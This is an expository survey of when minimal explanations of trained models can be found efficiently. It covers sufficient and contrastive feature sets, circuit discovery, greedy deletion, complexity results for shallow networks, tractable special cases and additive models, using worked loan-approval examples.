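# When minimal explanations of trained models can be found efficiently

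## What is a minimal explanation, and what makes one costly to find?

A minimal explanation of a trained model is a set of parts, as small as possible, that suffices for something the model does. The parts may be *features*, the coordinates of the model's input, such as the pixels of an image or the income of a loan applicant. They may also be *components*, the internal pieces of a neural network, such as its neurons or the connections between them. Researchers in explainable AI mostly work with features and look for the ones that determined a prediction. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks into understandable pieces, mostly work with components. Either way, n parts have 2^n subsets, and nobody knows a fast way to find the smallest sufficient one for neural networks in general, though fast methods exist for some kinds of model.

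The complete input is always a sufficient explanation of a prediction, but an uninformative one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that a sufficient set is more informative the fewer features it fixes. For the internal workings of networks, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) add in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that a short description should also help people predict and control the network. If a description has no unnecessary parts, removing any one of them breaks the behaviour it accounts for. Most theoretical papers take the preference for smaller sets as given, though these may not always be better for human readers.

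### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes-or-no features of an applicant: a guarantor (x1), a steady income (x2) and savings (x3). The model approves anyone who has a guarantor or has both a steady income and savings. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, this is f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3). An applicant with all three, the input (1,1,1), is approved.

For a set S of features, write (x_S; z_rest) for the input that takes the features in S from x and all the others from some second input z. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definition. S is a *sufficient set* for the input x if

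for all z: f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x).

A set S is sufficient if fixing the values of its features keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. Many papers call such a set a "sufficient reason" or an "abductive explanation". For our applicant, {1} is sufficient because a guarantor secures approval under all four combinations of income and savings. The set {2,3} is also sufficient, but {2} is not, because the model refuses someone with a steady income but no guarantor and no savings. Of the eight subsets, five are sufficient: {1}, {2,3}, {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3}.

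A *contrastive set* concerns what would have to change for the result to be different. S is contrastive for x if

there is a z with f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x).

Here the features in S change and the rest keep their values. The applicant is refused only if they lose the guarantor and at least one of the other two assets. So {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} are contrastive, but no single feature is.

A set of features S is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set, which makes it a *hitting set* in the language of combinatorics. If S shares no feature with some contrastive set, then every feature in that contrastive set can change while S stays fixed, so the prediction can flip and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, the features outside S form a contrastive set that shares no feature with S. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*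 (2020) derived this duality from an older theorem about inconsistent logical formulas. In the example, the minimal sets that contain a feature from both {1,2} and {1,3} are {1} and {2,3}. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes a practical use of the duality. It is often quicker to collect contrastive sets and compute the smallest set that hits them all than to search for a smallest sufficient set directly.

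"Minimal" can mean two things. A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is sufficient. It is *smallest* if no sufficient set has fewer members, which papers usually call "cardinality-minimal". The set {1} is both, while {2,3} is only subset-minimal because {1} has fewer members. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal set can be far from smallest. For the model x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND x100) at the all-ones input, the two subset-minimal sets have 1 member and 99 members.

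Even the smallest set leaves out information. A clerk who tells the applicant "you had a guarantor" is right but omits that the applicant would have qualified without one. The guarantee also covers only the predicted class, as *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes. Two applicants who fit the same explanation get the same answer, but the model may be much more confident about one of them.

The explanations so far are *local*, meaning that each covers a single input, here one applicant. A *global* explanation is a set of features that suffices for every input at once, so f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) has to hold for all x as well as all z. For the lender's model, only the full set {1,2,3} is globally sufficient, because each feature decides the outcome for some applicant. Income decides it for an applicant with savings and no guarantor, savings for one with income and no guarantor, and a guarantor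 for one with neither income nor savings. Bassan and colleagues recall from earlier work that, under this strict definition, a model has exactly one subset-minimal global set, which consists of every feature that is not completely redundant. In practice, that may be all of them.

### Circuits and their tests

Leaving a component out of a network takes more care than leaving a feature free, because later layers still need some input from it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the network as a graph whose nodes and edges stand for neurons, image filters, attention heads (the units with which a language model moves information between words) or other components the investigator chooses. A *circuit* is a subgraph proposed as the part responsible for some behaviour. The investigator replaces the activations of components outside the circuit with zeros,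 averages, or values sampled from other inputs, which is called *patching*. A *faithfulness test* then returns yes or no, depending on whether the patched circuit reproduces the full network's output closely enough. The test may require an average error below some threshold on a sample of inputs, or a proof that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance throughout a continuous region of inputs.

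The lender's model can be written as a small network in which component A passes on x1, component B computes x2 AND x3, and a final gate outputs 1 if it receives a 1 from either. With zeros as patches, the circuits {A} and {B} each pass the test on the input (1,1,1). If the test requires agreement on all eight inputs, only the complete network passes, because {A} outputs 0 for the applicant (0,1,1) and {B} outputs 0 for the applicant (1,0,0), while the network outputs 1 for both. If the patches are ones instead of zeros, even the empty circuit passes on (1,1,1), since the final gate receives a 1 from the patches. A claim that a circuit is minimal therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs, patches and tolerance were used.

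The terms "subset-minimal" and "smallest" also apply to circuits, with the faithfulness test replacing sufficiency. Circuit researchers also use weaker terms, such as *locally minimal*, for a circuit that fails if any single component is removed, and *quasi-minimal*, for a circuit that fails if one known component is removed. Here too, an irreducible circuit need not be the smallest. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván present circuits that meet an established set of criteria, including minimality, even though smaller circuits meet the same criteria.

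### Greedy deletion

The standard way to find a subset-minimal set is greedy deletion. The algorithm starts with all the features and goes through them once, in some order. If the set still passes the test without the current feature, the algorithm discards that feature for good; otherwise it keeps it. The table shows the procedure for the approved applicant in two different orders.

| Order | Feature tried | Set without it | Sufficient? | Result |
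|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | {2,3} | yes | drop 1 |
| | 2 | {3} | no, (0,0,1) gives a refusal | keep 2 |
| | 3 | {2} | no, (0,1,0) gives a refusal | keep 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | {1,2} | yes | drop 3 |
| | 2 | {1} | yes | drop 2 |
| | 1 | { } | no, (0,0,0) gives a refusal | keep 1 |

The first run returns {2,3} and the second returns {1}. Both are irreducible, but only {1} is smallest. Of the six orders, the two that begin with feature 1 end at {2,3} and the other four end at {1}. In the hundred-feature version of the model, an order that begins with feature 1 returns 99 features, even though one would be enough.

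A single pass is enough if the test is *monotone*, meaning that whenever a set passes, every set containing it passes too. Equivalently, when a set fails, all its subsets fail. The algorithm keeps feature 2 while other features are still in the set and never rechecks it, but with a monotone test no recheck is needed. If the algorithm kept feature i, then the set it held at that moment failed without i. The final set is a subset of that earlier set, so it also fails without i. Any proper subset of the final set lacks at least one such feature, so it fails too. The result is therefore subset-minimal, and removing features in pairs or larger groups cannot improve on it.

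The sufficiency test for features is always monotone. If fixing some features guarantees the prediction, fixing more also guarantees it, because the prediction then has to hold only on a subset of the same inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) stresses that this is true of any classifier, and that the contrastive test is monotone too, because freeing more features only adds ways to flip the prediction. The sufficiency argument requires the prediction to hold whatever the other features do. If the prediction only has to hold with high probability, monotonicity can fail.

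Monotonicity here is a property of the sufficiency test. A model is monotone in a different sense if its output never falls when a feature rises. The lender's model is also monotone in that sense, but the model "exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1" is not, since raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers its output when x1 is 1. Its sufficiency test is still monotone, as is every other model's. Tests for circuits are not guaranteed to be monotone, because putting a component back into a working circuit may disturb it. Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass yields a subset-minimal circuit if the faithfulness test is monotone, and that the pass may fail to do so if the test is not.

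### Two costs in one

The cost of a search is the number of checks multiplied by the cost of each check.

Testing every subset of 100 features takes about 10^30 checks, while greedy deletion takes 100. Marques-Silva, Janota and Belov show in *Minimal Sets over Monotone Predicates in Boolean Formulae* that even fewer can be enough for any problem of finding a subset-minimal set under a monotone test. Their algorithm drops one element, then two more, then four more, for as long as the test passes. When the test first fails, the algorithm uses binary search to find an element that has to stay, sets it aside, and starts again from one. With m elements, and at most k of them in any minimal set, the number of tests grows in proportion to k + k log(m/k). For m = 1,000 and k = 10, that is roughly 80 tests, against 1,000 for greedy deletion. The saving depends on the explanation being small compared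 with the input. An older method called QuickXplain, which repeatedly splits the elements in half, has the same theoretical bound, but it did poorly in their experiments on logical formulas, where minimal sets often contain most of the elements left to examine.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find a smallest set, and the time each check takes depends heavily on the kind of model. A naive check of {1} in the lender's model runs through the four combinations of the other two features. With 100 features of which 10 are fixed, there are 2^90 combinations. For a decision tree, one can instead cross out the branches that contradict the fixed values and see whether all the remaining leaves agree. For a single linear unit, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, one sets each free feature to its least favourable value and evaluates the unit once. Barceló and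 colleagues confirm that the check is fast for both models and prove that it is hard for neural networks with hidden layers.

For networks, the usual tool is a *verifier*, software that either proves that a property holds for every input in a region or finds a violation. Hadad and colleagues ran greedy deletion on the neurons of a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, once using sampled inputs as the test and once using a verifier. The verifier raised the average time per circuit from 0.31 seconds to about 612 seconds, but all of the verified circuits stayed faithful throughout the surrounding region of inputs, compared with only 19% of the sampled ones.

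"Efficient" can thus refer to the number of checks or to the time each check takes. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes both for general networks. Finding a smallest sufficient set can take exponentially many verifier calls, finding a subset-minimal one takes a number proportional to the number of features, and every call is itself a hard problem. The paper lets free features move only within a small distance of their original values, a common restriction that makes verification more manageable. For neural additive models, which add up separate contributions from each feature, it reduces the number of calls in the main search to logarithmic in the number of features, though each call still goes to a verifier. With decision trees, each check is fast, and so is greedy deletion as a whole, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding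 a smallest set remains hard because there may be too many candidates to check.

### The vocabulary of hardness

Complexity theory makes "fast" and "hard" precise. A problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Checking whether a set is sufficient for a decision tree is in P.

A problem is in *NP* if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether a given set is contrastive for a neural network is in NP, because the altered input is the proof and one run of the network checks it. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast algorithm for it would give fast algorithms for all of them. Hardly any complexity theorists believe such an algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it impossible. Computing a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. A problem is *NP-complete*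 if it is both NP-hard and in NP.

The question whether a set is *sufficient* for a network is the reverse, because the answer "no" has a short proof, which is a single input that keeps the fixed values and changes the prediction. Finding a smallest sufficient set combines the difficulty of choosing a set with that of checking it. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that every completion, that is, every way of filling in the remaining features, gives the same prediction. Even a correct guess does not come with a quick proof, because every completion must still be checked. Problems of the form "there is a choice such that for all responses" make up the *second level of the polynomial hierarchy*, which theorists strongly believe to be harder than NP. In the lender example with k = 1, the guess is {1} and there are four completions to check. For neural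 networks with hidden layers, the problem is among the hardest on that level.

Hard problems sometimes become manageable when one particular quantity is small. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines a problem as *fixed-parameter tractable* in a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time g(k) multiplied by a fixed power of the input size, where g can grow arbitrarily fast. The textbook example, which Barceló and colleagues also use, is Vertex Cover. The task is to choose at most k points in a network so that every line between points has at least one chosen end. An algorithm can take any line with no chosen end, try adding each of its two ends to the cover, and repeat. It stops after k choices, so it explores at most 2^k possibilities. With k = 10 that is 1,024, whether the network has a hundred points or a million. The lender's model provides a small instance if its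 two minimal contrastive sets, {1,2} and {1,3}, are drawn as lines between points 1, 2 and 3. The smallest cover is {1}, which is also the smallest sufficient set.

Clique is a similar-looking problem in which the goal is to find k points that are all connected to each other. The obvious method tries every group of k points, and for ten points out of a thousand there are about 10^23 groups. The running time grows as the size of the network raised to a power that increases with k, and theorists widely believe that no algorithm can avoid this. A problem at least as hard as Clique in this sense is called *W[1]-hard*. W[1]-hardness is evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter tractable, just as NP-hardness is evidence that a problem is not in P. For explanations, k might be the size of the explanation, the depth of a network or the number of trees in a model. The same problem can be fixed-parameter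 tractable for one of these quantities and W[1]-hard for another.

All these terms describe the worst case over a class of models, and a particular model may be much easier. In practice, one can also tackle NP-complete problems by translating them into the satisfiability problem of logic, for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues suggest this approach for finding a circuit of bounded size that reproduces a network's output on one input. The same search over all inputs belongs to the second level, where they see no such translation.

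## Does a shallow or small network make the search easy?

Finding a minimal explanation can be hard even for a shallow network. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no fast algorithm finds a smallest sufficient set for every network with one hidden layer, or a smallest circuit for every network with two hidden layers. Also requiring the weights and the explanation to be small does not make either problem fixed-parameter tractable. Limiting the number of input features or candidate components does make the search easier, because one can then try every combination.

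### Trees, linear units and networks compared

Barceló and colleagues compared decision trees, single linear units and neural networks on four questions about one input, using only yes-or-no features. Each neuron in their networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the *bias*. Every neuron except the last outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is called the *ReLU* function. The last neuron outputs 1 if its result is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

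Two more complexity classes appear in their results. *coNP* is defined like NP, except that the "no" answers have short proofs instead of the "yes" answers. *#P* contains counting problems, such as counting the inputs that make a logical formula true, and theorists believe that its hardest problems are harder than anything in NP.

| Question about one input | Decision tree | Linear unit | Network with hidden layers |
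|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the prediction? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | P | complete for the second level |
| With these features fixed, how many completions does the model accept? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are in the hardest class in every row, while trees and linear units are each easier than the other on one problem. A smallest sufficient set is easy to find for a linear unit but not for a tree, whereas counting completions exactly is easier for a tree. Exact counting is not easy for a linear unit, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count as closely as one likes. No such algorithm is likely to exist for networks.

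The hardness results for networks rely on the ability of networks to compute any logical formula. A neuron with weight −1 and bias 1 turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it computes NOT. A neuron with n inputs, weights of 1 and bias −(n−1) outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1, so it computes AND. NOT and AND are enough to build every formula, so a hard question about formulas becomes a hard question about networks of similar size. Barceló and colleagues point out that all their hardness results for networks hold even for a small, fixed number of layers.

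### The same questions about circuits

Adolfi and colleagues similarly analyzed circuits in ReLU networks, with single neurons as the components. The table gives their main results. "Given inputs" means one input or a finite list of them, and "all inputs" means every input the network could receive. Removing a neuron means setting its output to 0.

| Question | Given inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
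| Sufficient circuit: do some k or fewer neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | complete for the second level |
| Ablation: does removing some k or fewer neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can k or fewer neurons, with activations copied from a run on another input, produce the output of that run? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: do some k or fewer neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
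| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit | P | open |

The first row shows a clear gap between the two columns. Checking that a circuit reproduces the output on a given input takes only one run, so only choosing the neurons is hard. Checking that it does so on all inputs is hard too. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit looks faithful on a dataset but fails on other inputs. The difficulty can only be part of the explanation, because a test on a sample gives no guarantee outside the sample, whatever method produced the circuit.

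The search remains hard even if an approximate answer is enough. Adolfi and colleagues considered algorithms that return a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, algorithms that come within any chosen percentage of it, and three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally give a wrong answer or take too long. Under standard conjectures, no efficient algorithm of any of these kinds exists for sufficient, ablated, patched or necessary circuits. For sufficient sets of features, the *Appendix* (2025) to their paper also shows that no fast algorithm can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest size, even a factor of a thousand, unless problems like Clique are fixed-parameter tractable.

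The counting results matter because a heuristic search is more likely to succeed if good circuits are plentiful. Counting them exactly before the search is itself intractable, even when the network is shallow.

The open entries concern the most natural weaker goal, an irreducible circuit with no limit on its size. Such a circuit always exists, since one can start with the whole network and remove neurons until no more can be removed. That point is hard to recognize when the faithfulness test is not monotone. Hadad and colleagues' later result on greedy deletion covers monotone tests but does not settle the general case. A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find for given inputs.

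### Why one hidden layer is enough

Suppose a lender wants proof of identity, address, income and savings. An identity card proves identity and address, a payslip proves address and income, and a bank statement proves income and savings. The lender approves an applicant whose documents together prove all four.

A network with one hidden layer can apply this rule. It has one input per document, which is 1 if the applicant has submitted the document. It has one hidden unit per requirement, which fires if at least one submitted document proves that requirement. The output fires if all four hidden units fire.

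When an applicant has submitted all three documents, a set of them is sufficient if it guarantees approval with or without the others. The worst case is that all the others are missing, so running the network once with their inputs at 0 shows whether the set is sufficient.

| Documents held fixed | Requirements proved without the others | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| identity card | 1, 2 | no |
| payslip | 2, 3 | no |
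| bank statement | 3, 4 | no |
| identity card and payslip | 1, 2, 3 | no |
| payslip and bank statement | 2, 3, 4 | no |
| identity card and bank statement | 1, 2, 3, 4 | yes |

The smallest sufficient set therefore has two members. Finding it means solving an instance of *Set Cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Here the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}. Any collection of sets can be turned into a network this way, and Set Cover is NP-hard, so finding smallest sufficient sets for networks with one hidden layer is NP-hard too.

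The network is an ordinary one built from ReLU neurons, with one hidden neuron for each requirement. Each hidden neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from every document that proves its requirement, so it outputs 1 if the applicant has none of these documents and 0 otherwise. The output neuron has a bias of 0 and a weight of −1 from each hidden neuron, so its sum reaches 0 only if no requirement is missing. All weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1, however many documents and requirements there are.

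Looking only for small explanations does not help much either. A fixed-parameter algorithm, with the size of the explanation as the parameter, would also solve *Dominating Set*, the special case of Set Cover in which each set consists of a point in a graph and its neighbours. Dominating Set is W[2]-hard, and so at least W[1]-hard, which makes such an algorithm unlikely to exist. The *Appendix* uses a network built from Dominating Set for its result on constant factors, and another built from Clique to prove hardness with a single hidden layer, whereas earlier proofs needed more layers.

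In the document network, checking a set takes a single run, so the only difficulty is choosing among sets. Greedy deletion therefore finds an irreducible set quickly, though not always a smallest one.

### When the check itself is hard

In other networks with one hidden layer, even the check is hard. These networks can represent a logical formula made of brackets joined by AND, such as (x1 OR NOT x2 OR x3) AND (…). Each bracket has a hidden neuron that outputs 1 when the bracket is false. For the bracket shown, this neuron computes ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3), which is 1 only if x2 is 1 and both x1 and x3 are 0. The output neuron is 1 if every hidden neuron is 0, so the network outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true.

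If the output for some input is 0, the empty set of features is sufficient exactly when the output is 0 for every input, which means that the formula can never be true. Deciding this is coNP-complete. Knowing in advance that the explanation is small doesn't help, because even an explanation with no features is hard to check.

This difficulty remains even for global explanations, which have only one minimal version. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that deciding whether a given feature can be dropped is coNP-complete for models that are logical circuits, even with only two possible outputs. The minimal set is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of feature values can occur. For example, if every applicant has either both a steady income and savings or neither, each of these features can replace the other, and there may be several minimal sets. Deciding whether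 one of them fits within a size limit is then complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Simas also gives an example of how much the range of inputs matters. A classifier of handwritten digits reads sixteen image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve its predictions on 510 held-out inputs, but fifteen are needed to preserve them on all 4^16 combinations, about 4.3 billion. The classifier is a decision tree, so Simas could check all the combinations by comparing the tree's leaves instead of running through each one.

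### Small circuits in shallow networks

The proof for circuits uses Clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected points in a graph. The *Appendix* turns the graph into a network with an input neuron, one neuron per point, one neuron per line and an output neuron. For example, a graph with points 1 to 4 and the lines 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 becomes a network of ten neurons. When the input is 1, every point neuron outputs 1. Each line neuron adds the signals from the neurons at its two ends and subtracts 1, so it outputs 1 if both are present and 0 if either is missing.

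To look for three mutually connected points, we set the output neuron to fire only if at least three line neurons are active. The full network has four, so it fires. A circuit of eight neurons that also fires needs the input, the output and three line neurons, which leaves room for only three point neurons. Three lines with only three end points among them must form a triangle. In this graph, points 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, so the circuit exists. In a graph without a triangle, no circuit of this size would work.

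The construction always has four layers, counting the input and output, and all of its non-zero weights are 1. The size of the circuit depends only on k, the number of mutually connected points sought. When k is 10, the circuit has 10 + 45 + 2 = 57 neurons, even if the graph has a million points. If the search for a circuit were fixed-parameter tractable in the depth, the weights, the circuit size or all of these together, Clique would be fixed-parameter tractable too.

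Depth does matter on a finer scale, at least for finding how few features must change to alter a prediction. Barceló and colleagues treat the number of changes as the parameter and assume that the weights do not have too many digits. They place the problem for networks with 3t + 3 layers between level t and level 3t + 7 of a hierarchy of parameterized classes. If all levels of the hierarchy are distinct, as theorists assume, the problem is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. A fixed-parameter algorithm is still unlikely for 6-layer networks, because the problem is already hard for the first level.

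### Which limits do help

If a network has only a few yes-or-no features, a computer can run it on every possible input, store the answers and look them up to check each possible explanation. Ten features require 1,024 runs. There are 3^10, or about 59,000, ways to choose which features to fix and how to fill in the rest, so the computer can check every set of fixed features almost instantly. Twenty features require about a million runs and 3.5 billion look-ups, which is still manageable. Thirty require about a billion runs and 200 trillion look-ups. The network's depth affects only the time per run, so the method works for large networks whose input is a short form, but not for those whose input is an image or text.

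The *Appendix* states this as fixed-parameter tractability in the number of inputs. It gives the same result for a network's *width*, the largest number of neurons in any layer. This holds only because the input layer counts as a layer, so a narrow network has few inputs.

For circuits, the search is fixed-parameter tractable in the total number of neurons, and so also in depth and width together. The algorithm tries every circuit. With 20 neurons there are about a million, and each additional neuron doubles the number. Exhaustive search is therefore useful mainly for toy networks, where researchers can use its exact answers to test faster methods.

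A more practical option is to restrict the search to a small set H of candidate components. In the robustness question, the investigator chooses a set H of neurons and asks whether the output stays the same when any k of them are removed. If H has 15 members, there are at most 32,768 removals to try, however large the rest of the network is. The same enumeration finds the smallest subset of H that must be kept to preserve the output for a given input, provided everything outside H is left in place. The result is minimal only relative to H, and the search will miss any important neurons outside it.

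For all inputs, the results table in Adolfi and colleagues lists the robustness question as tractable only if H and the number of inputs are both small, and marks the case of a small H alone as open. The paper's text says more loosely that a small H is enough for both versions, but the proof in the *Appendix* also requires a small number of inputs, because its algorithm runs each altered network on every input.

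A small H is not enough by itself unless P = NP. Suppose we add a hidden neuron that always outputs 1 to the formula network above, and adjust the output neuron so that it can fire only if it receives the new neuron's signal. Removing the new neuron then changes the output for some input exactly when the formula can be true. The question is therefore coNP-hard even if H contains only one neuron.

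A limit on the size of the explanation helps most with contrastive sets. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) observes that for any model that runs quickly, one can flip each group of up to k yes-or-no features in turn and see whether the prediction changes. With 100 features and k = 3, this takes 166,750 runs, which is easy for most networks. With k = 10, it takes about 19 trillion. The method does not work for sufficient sets, because one run does not show that a set is sufficient.

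### Models whose wiring is close to a tree

Another possibility is to limit the pattern of connections. *Treewidth* measures how close a graph is to being a tree. It is defined by covering the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranging the groups in a tree. Every two connected nodes must appear together in some group, and the groups that contain a given node must form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes this size as small as possible. A tree has treewidth 1. If deleting t nodes turns a graph into a tree, the graph's treewidth is at most t + 1. *Rank-width* is a related measure that can also be small for dense graphs with a regular pattern. A graph of treewidth t has rank-width at most 3·2^(t−1), so a bound on treewidth also bounds rank-width.

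The main theorem of Ordyniak and colleagues covers logical circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates and a fixed number of *majority gates*, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. For these circuits, finding a smallest sufficient set is fixed-parameter tractable in the rank-width. The same holds for finding a smallest contrastive set, or a shortest rule that guarantees a given class for every input that matches it. The lender's original model, x1 OR (x2 AND x3), is a tree, so it has the smallest possible treewidth for a connected circuit.

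The proof uses a formula for "S is sufficient" in a logic that can refer to sets of gates. The formula is true exactly when every consistent assignment of values to the gates that agrees with the input on S gives the same output. Its length does not depend on the size of the circuit. A general algorithm from graph theory then finds the smallest set that satisfies the formula, in time that is polynomial in the size of the circuit but exponential or worse in the rank-width.

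Combining the votes of several decision trees takes only one majority gate. Consequently, the search is fixed-parameter tractable for such models if there are few trees and each has few leaves of its rarer class. This guarantee is weak in practice. For ten trees with three such leaves each, the bound on the rank-width is 3·2^30, about 3 billion, and the running time grows steeply with the rank-width. The true rank-width may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee a practical algorithm at that size.

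The theorem does not cover most neural networks. A neuron compares a weighted sum with a threshold, much as a majority gate compares a count with a threshold, and the theorem allows only a fixed number of majority gates. Treewidth does not help with ordinary layers either, because a pair of fully connected layers with m neurons each has treewidth m. Ordyniak and colleagues also contrast the models they study with neural networks.

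### Do worst-case results matter for trained networks?

These results are limited evidence about the networks people use, because nobody trained the networks in the proofs and a few difficult networks are enough to prove a hardness theorem. A problem can also have a huge number of candidate solutions and still be easy. The *Appendix* notes that a graph can have exponentially many spanning trees, which connect all its points without loops, yet one with the smallest total edge weight is easy to find.

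For features, however, the difficulty depends on the rule a network computes, not on where its weights came from. Any network that has learned the document rule has the same sufficient sets as the hand-built one, and checking that every requirement is covered is an ordinary task for a model. So training can produce hard cases, though this does not show that they are common. A lender who accepts only a dozen documents can try every combination.

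Circuits also depend on the weights, so finding them in trained networks might be easier than in the worst case. One possible reason is redundancy, since a search is more likely to find a circuit if many circuits produce the same behaviour. The *Appendix* points out that these circuits would be competing explanations, with no obvious reason to prefer the first one found. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against structure that makes circuits easy to find in general, but they still recommend looking for it, since an algorithm can exploit a known structure and still have a guarantee.

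### What a verifier can do

When a model has no special structure, the practical way to get a guaranteed feature explanation is to combine greedy deletion with a verifier. Tools such as VeriX+ and FaVeX do this for neural networks, saving time by testing features in groups. If the free features may move only a limited distance, as is usual, the explanation does not cover arbitrary changes to the image or form.

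A plain greedy pass calls the verifier once per feature. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, so the pass takes 13 minutes at one second per call. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph needs 50,176 calls if each pixel is treated as a single feature, which takes about 14 hours at the same speed. Calls also tend to take longer for larger networks. If a call times out, the algorithm has to keep the feature. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain features that could have been removed with a longer time limit.

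Finding a smallest sufficient set requires a different procedure, based on the duality between sufficient and contrastive sets. The algorithm keeps a list of the contrastive sets found so far and computes a smallest set that hits all of them. The verifier then checks whether this set is sufficient. If it is, no sufficient set is smaller, because every sufficient set must hit every contrastive set on the list. If it is not, the verifier returns an input that changes the prediction, which gives a new contrastive set to add to the list.

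For the applicant with three documents, the algorithm starts with an empty list and tries the empty set. The verifier finds that an applicant without documents is refused. The algorithm shrinks the set of missing documents to a minimal contrastive set, for example the identity card alone, since nothing else proves identity. Next it tries the identity card, and the verifier finds a refusal when the other two documents are missing. The algorithm shrinks these two to the bank statement, since nothing else proves savings. The smallest set that hits both contrastive sets is the identity card and the bank statement, and the verifier confirms that it is sufficient. This example took three calls to the verifier, but the number of calls is exponential in the worst case.

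## Which models let features be ranked one at a time?

Features can be ranked one at a time in *additive models*, which compute a separate term for each feature and add the terms up. In these models, the most that freeing a feature (letting its value vary) can shift the score toward a different prediction is the same whichever other features are free. A program can sort the features by this maximum shift, free those with the smallest shifts first, and stop just before the prediction could change. The features still fixed form a smallest sufficient set. The program doesn't have to search through combinations of features, as it would for a general network, but computing the maximum shift for a single feature may still be hard.

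### Harm and slack

An additive model computes the score

s(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n)

and predicts 1 if the score is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it predicts 1 for the input x. The *slack* is s(x), the amount by which the score can fall before the prediction changes. The *harm* of feature i is the most that its own term can fall:

h_i = f_i(x_i) − min f_i(z_i), where z_i runs over the allowed values of the feature.

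If the features vary independently, all the free ones can take their worst values at once. The lowest possible score is then s(x) minus the total harm of the free features, so a set is sufficient exactly when the harms of the features outside it total no more than the slack. For a prediction of 0, a feature's harm is the largest rise in its term instead of the largest fall, and the total must be strictly less than the distance to the threshold.

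For example, suppose a linear unit has four yes-or-no features with weights 5, 3, 2 and 1, and outputs 1 if the weights of the features present add up to at least 6. With all four present, the total is 11, so the slack is 5. In the worst case a free feature is absent, so its harm equals its weight. The program frees the features with weights 1 and 2, for a total harm of 3. Also freeing the feature with weight 3 would raise the harm to 6, which exceeds the slack, so the program keeps the features with weights 5 and 3, which guarantee a total of at least 8.

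No single feature reaches 6, so two is the smallest possible size. The pairs {5,2} and {5,1} also reach 6. Greedy deletion can end with three features if the order is unlucky. If it starts with the feature of weight 5, it drops that feature, because the other three total exactly 6, and then it can't drop any of those three.

Ranking always works because if any k features are sufficient, the k most harmful ones are too. An exchange argument proves this. If a sufficient set of k features differs from the k most harmful, it contains some feature i that is not among them and lacks some feature j that is. Replacing i with j changes the total harm of the free features by h_i − h_j, which is zero or negative because j is at least as harmful as i, so the new set is also sufficient. Repeated swaps turn the original set into the k most harmful features.

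Barceló and colleagues use this ranking for linear units with yes-or-no features, including to find smallest contrastive sets. They free the most harmful features first until the total exceeds the slack. In the example, the weight 5 exactly uses up the slack, so a second feature has to change as well. The same argument would also apply to a network's components if their effects on the output added up, which some work on language models assumes as an approximation.

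The argument depends on counting every feature equally. If some features cost a lender more to document than others, sorting by harm would no longer be enough to find the explanation that is cheapest to document. Reaching a required total of harm at the lowest cost is the *knapsack problem*, which is NP-hard in general. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that the problem becomes easy when the goal is to use the fewest features, because each one counts as 1.

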